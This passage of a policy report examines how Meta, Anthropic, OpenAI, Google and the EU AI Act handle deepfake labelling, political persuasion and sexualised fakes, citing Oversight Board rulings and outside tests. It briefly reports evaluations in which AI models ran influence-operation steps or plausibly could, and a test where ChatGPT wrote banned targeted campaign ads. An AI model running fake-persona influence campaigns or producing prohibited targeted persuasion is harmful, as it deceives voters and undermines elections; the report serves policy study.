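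| Add provenance metadata and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools make | Partly implemented |
| Apply the High Risk and High Risk AI labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour criticized the refusal most strongly, calling it "a missed opportunity for structural clarity". Meta's rules on labels and disclosure are part of its misinformation standard. The Board argued for separating them because most uses of AI deceive nobody, and a label can tell viewers how something was made without implying that its maker deceived anyone. Keeping disclosure and misinformation rules in one standard blurs that difference, which upset the photographers in 2024.

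A separate standard would not have put a label on the Haifa video, though. Using the stronger labels more often is the change most likely to have done so, and Meta has neither accepted nor refused it. Mansour wrote that Meta had been assessing the feasibility of some earlier recommendations for more than two years. By Mansour's count, Meta has fully or partly carried out 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

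On crisis misinformation, Meta pointed to a list of "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which it draws up with outside experts before critical events. Mansour objects that the list works only for crises Meta can foresee. The list would also have done little in the Haifa case, where the Board agreed that the video posed no imminent physical danger.

### How often do labels appear?

Outside tests suggest that platforms fail to label most AI content. In 2025 Indicator uploaded about 500 AI-generated posts to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled roughly 30% of them. The Board cited this work in the Haifa ruling because it also covered Meta's own generators. Only some of the images and videos they produced had Content Credentials, the provenance metadata of the C2PA standard, and received the proper label. Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the industry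 coalition that maintains the standard.

The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same year, posting one video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. One video is weak evidence about any single platform, but the result agrees with Indicator's larger sample.

These tests probably overstate how often platforms label content meant to deceive, because the testers posted ordinary output from well-known tools, and a person who wants to deceive can strip the metadata first. Neither test shows what share of all the AI content on a platform has a label, because nobody knows how much there is. The Board was aware of this when it asked Meta to report how many High Risk and High Risk AI labels it applied in each quarter of 2026, and it said the missing total was no reason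 to withhold the figures.

### The councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album about a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. The caption accused her of tax evasion without giving evidence. One video, apparently made with AI, showed her saying that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. The album also contained a genuine photograph of her with other women at a protest against the far right.

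The councillor and another person reported the video, but no human reviewed their reports or the appeals that followed. The councillor told the Board that she had tried several times to have the video removed, including by going to the police, and that the words in it contradicted everything she stood for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026). The other person appealed to the Board, which took up the case in May 2026.

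Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains why the company left the video up. Its bullying rules forbid "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but do not protect adult public figures from it. Its hate speech rules did not apply because, in Meta's reading, the sentence concerned the actions of some refugees and did not equate all or most of them with criminals. Meta also thought the video did not need a label because it seemed "intended for comedic effect", which made a high risk of deception unlikely. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta also told the Board that no election or crisis was imminent and that few people had seen the post. The album had drawn a little over 5,000 views.

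The Oversight Board overruled Meta on 17 September 2026. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority ordered the video's removal as hate speech because it accused refugees, as an entire group, of serious and predatory sexual crime. A minority thought the video targeted the politician and her supposed views, and that political speech deserved a higher threshold for removal. The majority seems to have the better case on the wording alone, since nothing in the sentence limits "they" to some refugees, though the minority is surely right that the video's maker was aiming at the councillor.

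The members also disagreed about what should have happened had the video not been hate speech. The majority would have left it up with a High Risk AI label, and it found Meta's points about timing and reach "unconvincing". One minority thought that label too severe for what it saw as familiar political satire and preferred the "AI info" label. Another would have removed the video, partly because the harm was grave and partly because Meta applies few labels. The Board prefers labels to removal because they restrict speech less, but that preference makes sense only if Meta actually applies them.

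Meta has used its argument from comedy more than once. It gave the same reason, in the same words, for not labelling an AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar (Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician*). The video appeared during the 2026 election campaign, so Meta could not have relied on the absence of an election in that case. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) told the Board that Meta's threshold was too high, and that a label should apply whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

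The High Risk test concerns the effect on viewers, and the maker's intention to be funny is only indirect evidence of that effect. A joke deceives nobody if everyone recognises it as one, but the councillor's video looked realistic. Its main flaw, a slight mismatch between the sound and her face, was visible only on closer inspection, and someone who already believed the worst of her politics might not have looked that closely.

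### Would the 2020 rule have removed it?

The councillor's video is very close to what Facebook had in mind when it wrote the 2020 rule. AI appears to have made the video look authentic, and it would probably mislead someone into thinking that she had said words she never said. The rule also required that an average person would not notice the editing. The poor synchronisation counts against that a little, but the video probably meets this condition too, because the Board called the portrayal realistic.

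The only remaining question is whether the 2020 rule's exception for parody and satire would have applied. Facebook would have had to remove the video unless Meta read it as satire, as it did in 2026. Under the policy that replaced that rule, the false words alone could lead to a label at most, and Meta decided not to apply one.

So the 2024 change reduced protection against realistic AI videos of someone speaking, although it extended some protection to almost every other kind of fake. The 2020 rule also did not require a video to concern a matter of public importance. It would have covered a convincing AI video of a private citizen making a false confession, which the High Risk labels would probably not cover.

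The Board ordered the video removed because of what it alleged about refugees. None of Meta's rules treated the harm to the councillor, who was made to appear to say someone else's words, as a reason to remove it. If the fake had shown her promising to double council tax, then under the majority's reasoning it would have stayed on Facebook with a label.

### The campaigner

On the same day, the Board decided the case of a young Muslim woman in Europe. A news outlet had interviewed her as a volunteer for a campaign on menstrual health education for women and girls from ethnic minorities. Someone altered the footage to show her introducing herself as the holder of a new official health post, exercising absurdly, and giving diet advice while eating junk food. The alterations exposed her to worldwide abuse about her appearance, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*. Kitson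 (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* that altered videos and pictures of her drew tens of millions of views, including on Meta's platforms.

The campaigner was a private adult, so the rule on unwanted manipulated imagery protected her in principle. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up anyway because that rule did not cover "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct". Facebook's 2020 manipulated media rule covered invented words but not invented acts. Meta closed that gap for its labels in 2024, but a similar one remained in its bullying policy in 2026.

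The Board found that the video broke the bullying policy and ordered Meta to remove it. It also recommended widening the definition of unwanted manipulated imagery to include deepfakes of private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did. Meta agreed to remove the video within seven days and, where technically possible, to act on identical posts in the same context.

Taking the two cases together, the Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate to address the rapid rise of AI-generated content" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It recommended that Meta use the High Risk labels in more situations, rank posts with those labels lower in feeds, put a warning screen in front of some AI content, and punish accounts that repeatedly spread deceptive fakes. Kitson counts twelve recommendations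 across the two rulings, while Constantin counts nine. Demoting posts with High Risk labels would reverse one of the choices behind the 2024 policy, under which a label informed viewers but did not reduce the post's reach.

### What uploaders have to disclose

The AI info label on a video depends on the uploader, so it matters what a platform tells uploaders to disclose. A ruling of 8 December 2026 involved a page that was fairly open about using AI and called itself an "AI narrator". In January, the page posted a video of a Buddhist monk who seemed to be taking part in the Walk for Peace, a real march through the southern United States. The monk asked for love and prayers, and the caption asked for support and linked to a subscription page that described the project as unofficial and fictional.

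In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), a majority accepted these disclaimers and let the video stay, but found that it should have had an AI info label. The Board again described the labelling rules as unclear. A minority wanted the video removed because viewers had to click through to other pages to learn that the monk was not real. Both sides assumed that a notice on a profile does little to inform someone who sees the video in a feed.

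YouTube's disclosure rule, introduced in March 2024, took a different approach. It defines content mainly by what it shows, and it covers altered media as well as AI-generated media. Creators must disclose realistic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never took place. They need not disclose beauty filters, colour correction, clearly unrealistic scenes, or the use of AI to draft a script.

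TikTok bases its labeling rule on the use of AI and requires a label only when the content is realistic. By 2024, its community guidelines went further than Meta's in one respect, banning AI content that showed fake crisis events even if it was labeled. The Haifa video, which seems to have started on TikTok, should therefore not have been there.

| | Technique | What the uploader must disclose |
|---|---|---|
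| Meta | Any digital creation or alteration | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio |
| YouTube | Any meaningful alteration or synthesis | Realistic video of invented words, acts, scenes or changes to real events |
| TikTok | AI only | Realistic images, audio and video |

YouTube and Meta would require disclosure of the clip of the mayor who seems to laugh at a memorial service, but TikTok's AI rule would not, because the clip was made with ordinary editing software. TikTok requires uploaders to label a realistic AI photograph, whereas Meta's disclosure rule does not mention still images and its label depends on metadata. A person who posts both fakes on all three platforms therefore faces three different sets of obligations, none of them obviously careless. YouTube's list is probably the easiest for an ordinary person to apply, because creators know whether a scene happened but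 may not know whether their software used machine learning.

### The European Union's duty to disclose

The EU's AI Act now adds a legal duty to these private rules. Its definition of a deep fake, given in the first section, covers AI content that resembles something existing and could pass for genuine. Anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake must clearly disclose that the content is artificial by the time a viewer first encounters it.

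Under the Act, makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose a fake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Facebook's 2020 exception, by contrast, took satire out of the rule altogether. Under the European approach, Meta would still have had to label the councillor's video, and its view that the video was comic would have affected only how the label looked.

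Under the Act's timetable, the duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate duty requires companies that build AI generators to mark their output in machine-readable form, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply. If such marks become common, they should help platforms label content automatically, at least when nobody has tampered with the file.

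The duty to disclose falls only on "deployers", the people who use the AI system, and the term excludes those who do so for personal, non-professional purposes. A private person who fakes a councillor for fun is therefore probably outside it. The Haifa video meets every element of the definition of a deep fake, because AI made it, it purported to show an existing city, and it would falsely appear authentic. But the Facebook page may have copied it from TikTok, and on a literal reading someone who reposts another person's deep fake has not deployed anything.

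## How have AI developers redrawn the line around political persuasion?

Platforms apply their rules on fakes to finished posts, but an AI developer has to decide earlier, when somebody asks for the material. Many political requests involve no fakes. A candidate wants a leaflet, a charity wants a letter to a minister, or a party wants to know which voters care about bus fares. Campaigns exist to persuade, so a developer cannot treat persuasion itself as deception. But a model that can write an honest leaflet can also write ten thousand posts for people who do not exist. Since 2023 developers have tried several ways of separating honest campaigning from deception, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have diverged.

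### Subject, method or scale

A developer can ban a subject, such as campaigning or lobbying. This kind of ban is attractive because the subject is usually clear from the request. "Write a speech urging people to vote for Smith" is campaigning whoever asks. But the ban also blocks honest campaign leaflets, and it misses much of the activity of influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns that hide who is behind a message or fake public support for it. An influence operation may post about football and bread prices for months to build an audience, and none of that is campaign content.

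A ban on deceptive methods, such as fake accounts, hidden sponsors and forged statements, prohibits the deception without restricting honest campaigners. But developers can seldom tell from a request which method the user plans to use. A novelist, a teacher preparing a class debate and a lobbying firm with twenty fake accounts could all send the same request for twenty comments about a new bypass, each in a different voice.

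Scale is easier to observe than motive, because a developer can count messages. But a rule on scale needs a threshold, and an operator can stay under it by spreading the work over several accounts. Counting the messages produced can also miss harm that comes from how widely they are distributed. The January 2024 robocalls, in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting, needed only one short recording.

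Targeting fits none of these neatly. It is a method of using data about each voter to choose what to tell them, and it doesn't require lying. Parties did it by post long before language models. Critics object that it is invasive, and that a promise made privately to one voter escapes the scrutiny a public promise would get. A developer that decides to forbid only deception therefore still has to decide whether to allow targeting, and Anthropic has both allowed and forbidden it.

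A useful test case is a request from a party employee who uploads a list of a thousand voters, with each voter's age, neighbourhood and main concerns, and asks for a separate email to each of them in support of the party's candidate. The emails are truthful and the party signs them.

### Anthropic's early ban and its retreat

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from September 2023, barred businesses from "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and from political advocacy and lobbying. A separate rule banned all users from coordinated inauthentic behaviour and disinformation campaigns. Individuals could therefore use Anthropic's models for political campaigning if they avoided those methods, while businesses could not. A volunteer writing a leaflet on a personal account broke neither rule, but a consultancy sending a thousand campaign emails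 would have broken the first.

Anthropic removed that distinction in the version of 6 June 2024, which forbade all users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also forbade lobbying, including direct communication with officials to sway opinion on specific legislation. Taken literally, that covered a resident's letter to a councillor about a zebra crossing. The policy had no separate clause on voter targeting, but the ban on advocacy already covered campaign messages, targeted or not.

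In a note of 28 May 2024 in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), Anthropic gave the purpose of this update as "greater clarity". In a later review of its election work, it wrote that it had expanded its policies that May to address influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation and election interference. "Expanded" is the better word, at least compared with the 2023 text, since a rule for businesses had become a rule for everybody.

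Anthropic narrowed its broad ban on political content in a policy announced on 15 August 2025 that took effect a month later. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had thought a broad ban appropriate when nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes, but users complained that it also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic called the risks to democratic processes "still prominent", but judged that it could address them by prohibiting only uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that involve voter and campaign targeting.

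This change allowed the leaflet, the letter about the zebra crossing, and honest lobbying. The thousand emails remained forbidden, now under a clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Other clauses banned political movements that misrepresent their source or size, automated messages to voters or officials that conceal their artificial origin, and lobbying with fabricated facts. Scale still mattered in one clause, which banned systematic vote solicitation only where it could undermine the integrity of an election.

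For *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic tested whether its models would refuse 300 harmful election requests and help with 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate requests included creating campaign content, although the June 2024 policy had prohibited promoting a candidate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99.8% of cases.

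The scores fell when the test concerned a method that unfolds over a conversation. Anthropic simulated exchanges that followed the steps of an influence operation, with fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Lower scores would be expected if each step looks innocent alone. A failure rate of 6 to 10% is high when an operator can try again, though the test did not include the monitoring Anthropic adds after release.

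Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run such a campaign without human prompting. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic concluded that the models would still need substantial human direction. Even so, a rule that covered only the text a user publishes would have begun to fall short, because the model could now operate the accounts as well.

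### Anthropic's version of November 2026

Anthropic announced the next version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic said that its policy already prohibited this, but that the restrictions were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It gathered them into one new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which covers commercial as well as political deception.

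The section's clauses, in the policy that Anthropic now applies, forbid users to:

- run fake personas, accounts, outlets or organisations in order to mislead people about who is speaking or how widely a view is held;
- conceal on purpose who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials;
- distribute content through seemingly independent outlets to hide its common source;
- plant content that misrepresents its origin or independence where search engines and AI systems look for answers;
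- build or maintain tools for such campaigns, or sell any of this as a service.

Most of this looks like consolidation. Anthropic had banned coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in varying words, since 2023, and its 2024 policy covered fake reviews and fake personas. The clause about search engines and AI answers is the most novel. An older rule against fake personas would have covered many such sites, but it is not clear that it would have covered real companies that publish under their own names and pretend to corroborate one another independently.

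The shorter elections section changed in substance. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the texts and found that the clauses on personalised targeting and systematic vote solicitation had gone. The rule on synthetic media also moved from a test of intent to a test of effect. In 2025 it covered political content "designed to deceive or mislead voters". It now covers content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet. It mentions synthetic media only if nobody has disclosed that it is synthetic, so this particular clause does not cover an openly labelled fake.

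Journalism also came off the list of high-risk uses, which Rijo notes no longer includes automatic publishing. Earlier versions required human review and disclosure of AI for media content that a business generated automatically for publication. Fabricated news sites are still forbidden. An honest site no longer has to tell readers about its use of AI, but it must not deceive them about who is publishing.

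Accounts differed on whether Anthropic had tightened or loosened its rules. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the US midterms. Rijo instead stressed that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised targeting. Both are partly right, since Anthropic wrote more about deception and less about targeting. But the new text took effect nine days after the midterms on 3 November, so the 2025 ban on targeting still governed the campaign.

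The thousand emails are therefore no longer forbidden merely because they rely on profiles. Several other clauses could still catch them:

- Users may not send voters automated messages at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". A party that adds a line about AI is safe, and one that claims a volunteer wrote every email is not. The hard case is an email that simply leaves AI unmentioned. Concealing usually means more than staying silent, but Anthropic does not define it.
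- Users may not build profiles of individuals for third parties without those people's knowledge, but only where this furthers some other prohibited use. If the campaign is honest, that condition fails and the clause drops out.
- Users may not target people without consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, and this extends to analysis of data collected earlier. A list based on the electoral register probably passes. One that infers each voter's concerns from browsing history or membership of groups may not.

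So the answer now depends mostly on where the party got its data and what it tells recipients. This is a more precise test for the harms that worry critics of targeting, at least on privacy, but it is harder to apply because a spreadsheet rarely shows how its data was collected.

Two provisions outside the political sections of Anthropic's policy affect influence operations. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act if it learned that a user had violated the policy, and now may act if it suspects a violation. A rule against hidden sponsors almost needs this lower standard, since operators try to hide the proof, but the standard also exposes innocent users to more mistakes. The policy still lets Anthropic tailor restrictions by contract for government customers, which matters because some of the operators are governments. Anthropic's example of such an exception was foreign intelligence analysis,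 for which it kept the ban on disinformation campaigns.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the company's election integrity policies made up about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations if that figure is a share of the whole sample.

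The low rate is good evidence that ordinary users rarely ask for election misinformation, but weak evidence about influence operations. A firm running hundreds of accounts would more likely connect its own software to the model than type into the consumer app, and a request for a friendly post about local schools does not look like a violation.

### OpenAI's 2023 rule and what reporters found

OpenAI also began by restricting the subject as a whole. Its early policy listed "political campaigning or lobbying" among disallowed uses, next to malware and fraud. In March 2023 the company made the rule more specific. Users could not produce campaign materials in high volumes, personalise them to particular demographics, build chatbots that gave out campaign information or engaged in advocacy, or build products for campaigning. This left room for a single speech or leaflet, but the thousand emails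 broke the restrictions on both volume and personalisation.

In August 2023 the Washington Post tested the ban on personalised material. ChatGPT readily wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and another making the case for Biden to a city dweller in their twenties. Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the paper that the company wanted technical measures that would not also block useful material, such as campaigns for disease prevention. A filter that looks only for tailoring will block a message aimed at women in their forties whether it is about Trump or breast screening.

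People who wanted to comply were confused about scale. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether it was acceptable to train a model on political fundraising emails and have it write more of them. The user also asked what Malfacini had meant in indicating that the company's concern was "scaled use". Fundraising emails make that hard to answer, because a few specialised firms write most of the American ones for dozens of campaigns, and a firm's total may be enormous even if each campaign's order is modest.

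### January 2024 and the Dean Phillips bot

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024 and published its approach to that year's elections five days later. It would not let people build chatbots that pretended to be real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as local governments. It also ruled out applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools were at "personalized persuasion".

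The Mozilla Foundation (2024) tested the rule on the same day. Using an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and no special prompting, its researcher Jesse McCrosky generated personalised campaign ads for several kinds of American voter within about five minutes. The policy in force banned campaigning, "including generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Mozilla concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing the ban.

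The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that nobody had trained or instructed the model to refuse. McCrosky acknowledged that OpenAI might review accounts afterwards, and a handful of ads in one private chat is easy to miss. Within the week, the company enforced the rule against a far more visible violation.

Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, was challenging Biden for the party's nomination. We Deserve Better, a political action committee supporting him, paid for Dean.Bot, a chatbot that answered voters' questions in his voice before the New Hampshire primary. An AI start-up called Delphi built it on OpenAI's technology. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating a person without consent.

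The impersonation ground is weaker than the campaigning ground. Dean.Bot carried a notice that it was an AI tool and not the congressman, so it is doubtful whether it "pretended" to be anybody. The lack of consent is a stronger point, since a committee of this kind operates independently of the candidate's campaign. But the ban on campaigning was enough to settle the matter, so the prominent new rule about bots that pose as candidates was hardly necessary in the first well-known case about a candidate's bot.

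A policy that forbids only deception would probably have led to a different result. Under Anthropic's 2026 wording, the question would be whether Dean.Bot "falsely" appeared to come from Phillips or to speak on his behalf. A clear notice at the start of each conversation would be strong evidence that it did not. Whether that is a gap in the policy depends on what one thinks was wrong with Dean.Bot. Voters who read the notice knew they were talking to a bot, but they might still have mistaken its guess about Phillips's position on health care for his actual position.

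### OpenAI since the 2025 rewrite

OpenAI replaced the policy with a shorter one that took effect on 29 October 2025, though the new wording had been on its site since at least the start of that month. OpenAI presented it as a single set of rules for all its products. It cut the political rule to a few words in a list, banning "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", and removed the references to demographics and personalisation. A separate rule in the same policy forbids profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which might also cover a list of voters' concerns.

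Read literally, OpenAI's shorter wording made the ban broader. It doesn't mention volume or targeting, or define political campaigning, so it covers a speech or a leaflet for one council candidate. Policies like this only work if someone explains the terms elsewhere, which OpenAI has since done on its help site.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The definition turned a ban on a subject back into a ban on scale, and it allows much that the bare policy seemed to forbid:

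| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech, script or talking points for a person to deliver | Creating campaign emails, texts, robocalls or posts at scale, or automating their distribution |
| Brainstorming slogans that someone will deliver | Public-facing campaign chatbots |
| Analysing polls and campaign data | Working out which voter should receive which message |
| Internal memos, budgets and event planning | Individualised or segmented messages, even if a human reviews them first |

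The last entry on the right describes the thousand emails and rules out a campaign's most likely defence, that a person reviewed them. Many AI rules rely on human review as a safeguard, but here it makes no difference. That is consistent if the worry is the volume of tailored persuasion, since a person who approves all thousand emails doesn't reduce the number sent.

OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled", and its examples don't entirely settle the question. It lists campaign emails as a prohibited use, but a candidate who asks for help with one email to local party members has not obviously scaled anything. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates, adapts or distributes scaled messages. That test helps with software, but less with a leaflet that a volunteer prints two thousand times.

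The definition also measures scale by the number of messages rather than the size of the audience. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to draft a televised speech that ten million people might hear, because a person delivers it. A phone-bank script that five hundred volunteers read aloud is apparently fine too. OpenAI distinguishes people speaking with AI's help from AI producing the message that reaches the voter. That seems a reasonable distinction if the aim is to gain time, although it favours campaigns with many volunteers.

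The definition of campaigning covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, which leaves a further gap for issue advocacy. A mass mailing that condemns immigration in general, with no vote coming up, may fall outside the definition unless it amounts to lobbying or implied advocacy for a party. The separate bans on deceit and impersonation still apply. OpenAI's *Ad policies* set a simpler rule, excluding all political content from ads in ChatGPT.

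### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

Besides setting rules for users, OpenAI had also been measuring how persuasive its models were before releasing them. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities first published in December 2023, evaluators graded models from low to critical on persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and model autonomy. OpenAI would not deploy a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. For persuasion, "high" meant roughly the influence of a politician who could win a historic national election. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was rated "medium".

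In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Under the revised framework a tracked risk had to be, among other things, measurable, severe, and either immediate or irreversible.

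There are reasonable arguments for the change. Persuasion is hard to measure in a lab because it works gradually, the same message moves some people and not others, and evaluators can't realistically reproduce a national election. Influence operations also depend as much on accounts and distribution as on well-written text, so investigators who look for networks may catch more than a capability test would. People may also use a very persuasive model for good purposes, such as encouraging vaccination.

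OpenAI can now know less before release about how persuasive a model is. In January 2024 it justified its ban on campaigning applications by its uncertainty about how effective personalised persuasion would be. Measuring the persuasiveness of every major model, with consequences attached to the results, was one way to reduce that uncertainty. In April 2025 OpenAI named the campaigning ban as one of the substitutes for that measurement, and six months later it cut the ban to a few undefined words. The later definition on its help site therefore matters more than a help page usually would. That definition does not cover a model that persuades users in ordinary conversation with no campaign involved. OpenAI leaves that case to the Model Spec.

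### Google's contrast

Google also regulates the methods of persuasion, but in less detail. The December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* does not ban campaigning, lobbying, or producing political content in volume or for targeted audiences. It forbids misleading activities, including impersonating someone without disclosure and making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes. Several of these clauses apply only where the user acts "in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm.

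The intent requirement makes the rule narrow and violations hard to prove. But Google also restricted the chatbot itself. In December 2023 it announced that it would limit the election questions the chatbot would answer, and it put the limits into effect during 2024. These limits were much broader than the policy, since a user could ask Gemini about a candidate without breaking any rule and still get no answer.

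### The thousand emails, version by version

The table applies each text to the test request and two variations. The first is a single leaflet for a council candidate. The second is the same thousand emails, except that the party signs them as a residents' group it has invented.

| Version | A thousand tailored emails | One honest leaflet | Emails from an invented group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Forbidden for businesses | Forbidden for businesses | Forbidden |
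| Anthropic, June 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Probably allowed, depending on the data and on what recipients learn about AI | Allowed | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden on a literal reading | Forbidden |
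| OpenAI, October 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden on a literal reading | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, with its later definition | Forbidden, even after human review | Unclear, because "scaled" has no threshold | Forbidden |
| Google, December 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden, if the aim to deceive is clear |

The right-hand column hardly varies because developers have agreed since 2023 that an invented group may not speak for a party, and their revisions have mostly added detail about how such schemes work. They disagree about honest persuasion, and that disagreement has grown. In 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused the tailored emails, but by late 2026 a campaign could probably send them with Claude, though not with ChatGPT.

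Developers that permit tailored emails therefore have difficulty proving which requests are dishonest. The requests in the first and last columns can be identical except for the signature, which the party can change after the model has finished. OpenAI's rule prohibits both requests, so the company can apply it when it sees them. Because Anthropic's rule prohibits only the dishonest one, Anthropic has to find out whether the residents' group exists.

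## How did sexualised images of real people escape rules against nudity?

A fake sexual image can harm the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake, so rules on these images depend less on deception than on what the image shows and whether the person agreed to it. Meta and X both had rules on these points before AI tools let anyone digitally undress a stranger in a photograph by typing a sentence, but the wording of those rules did not fit the new images well.

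### "Derogatory sexualized photoshop"

In July 2024 the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) decided two cases. In one, an Instagram account that shared only AI-made images of Indian women posted a picture of an Indian public figure, nude and seen from behind, with her face visible. The same set of images included a similar picture of her in beachwear, probably the source of the nude one. In the other, a member of a Facebook group for AI creations posted an image of an American public figure, nude, with someone groping her breast. The caption named her.

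Meta's systems removed the American image automatically, because staff had already judged an identical copy and added it to a bank of forbidden images. A user reported the Indian image as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it, and later closed the user's appeal for the same reason. Meta took the image down only after the Board selected the case. Meta explained that it had banked the American image because of press reports and that there had been none about the Indian one, but private individuals can rarely count on press coverage.

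Both images broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", which sat in Meta's standard on bullying and harassment. Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) had extended the rule to public figures, as part of a package against "degrading or sexualized attacks". That history explains the wording, but the wording was a poor fit for AI nudes in several ways:

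- "Photoshop" still suggests manual editing, whereas generative models alter a picture automatically or create a new one.
- "Derogatory" suggests an insult. Meta's internal guidance told moderators to ask whether the target would probably not want the image, so the real test was closer to consent, a word that the public rule did not use. The user who posted the American image told the Board that the purpose was to entertain people, not to degrade anyone.
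- "Bullying" suggests that the poster is attacking someone. Research for the Board found that people also post these images to build an audience, earn money or send traffic to pornography sites.

The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such images removed, told the Board that it had never heard of the rule. It had been reporting AI nudes under Meta's standards on nudity and sexual exploitation instead.

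Those standards were weak substitutes. The nudity rule banned "fully nude close-ups of buttocks", but the Indian image was not a close-up as Meta defined one. The rule also banned images of someone squeezing a woman's breast, which covered the American image. Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (nude or sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without consent) required evidence that the person had not agreed, such as a vengeful caption, a press report of a leak, or a complaint from the person shown. Only the bullying rule therefore forbade the Indian image, and Meta recognised it as AI-made mainly from the hashtags and the account's name. The Board pointed out that Meta would not have removed a similar image without such clues.

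The Board asked Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", to replace "photoshop" with a general term for manipulated media, and to move the rule from its bullying standard to its standard on adult sexual exploitation. The move alone would have made things worse, because the exploitation standard required evidence of non-consent, whereas under the bullying rule sexualised edits were presumed unwanted. The Board therefore also recommended treating signs of AI or other manipulation as sufficient evidence of non-consent, and dropping, for manipulated images, the requirement that the imagery be "non-commercial or produced in a private setting".

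Meta's Oversight Board accepted that its approach might occasionally remove an image that someone had agreed to. It rejected a broader presumption that all intimate images are non-consensual, because Meta's automated tools would then have removed too much legitimate material. It also rejected labels, its preferred remedy for political fakes, because a label corrects a false belief, but the harm here comes from people sharing and viewing the image.

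The old phrase could also cover too much. The Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerned a parody film poster of the Democratic candidates Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. Meta had removed the poster as sexualised photoshop, then admitted its mistake.

### What Meta changed

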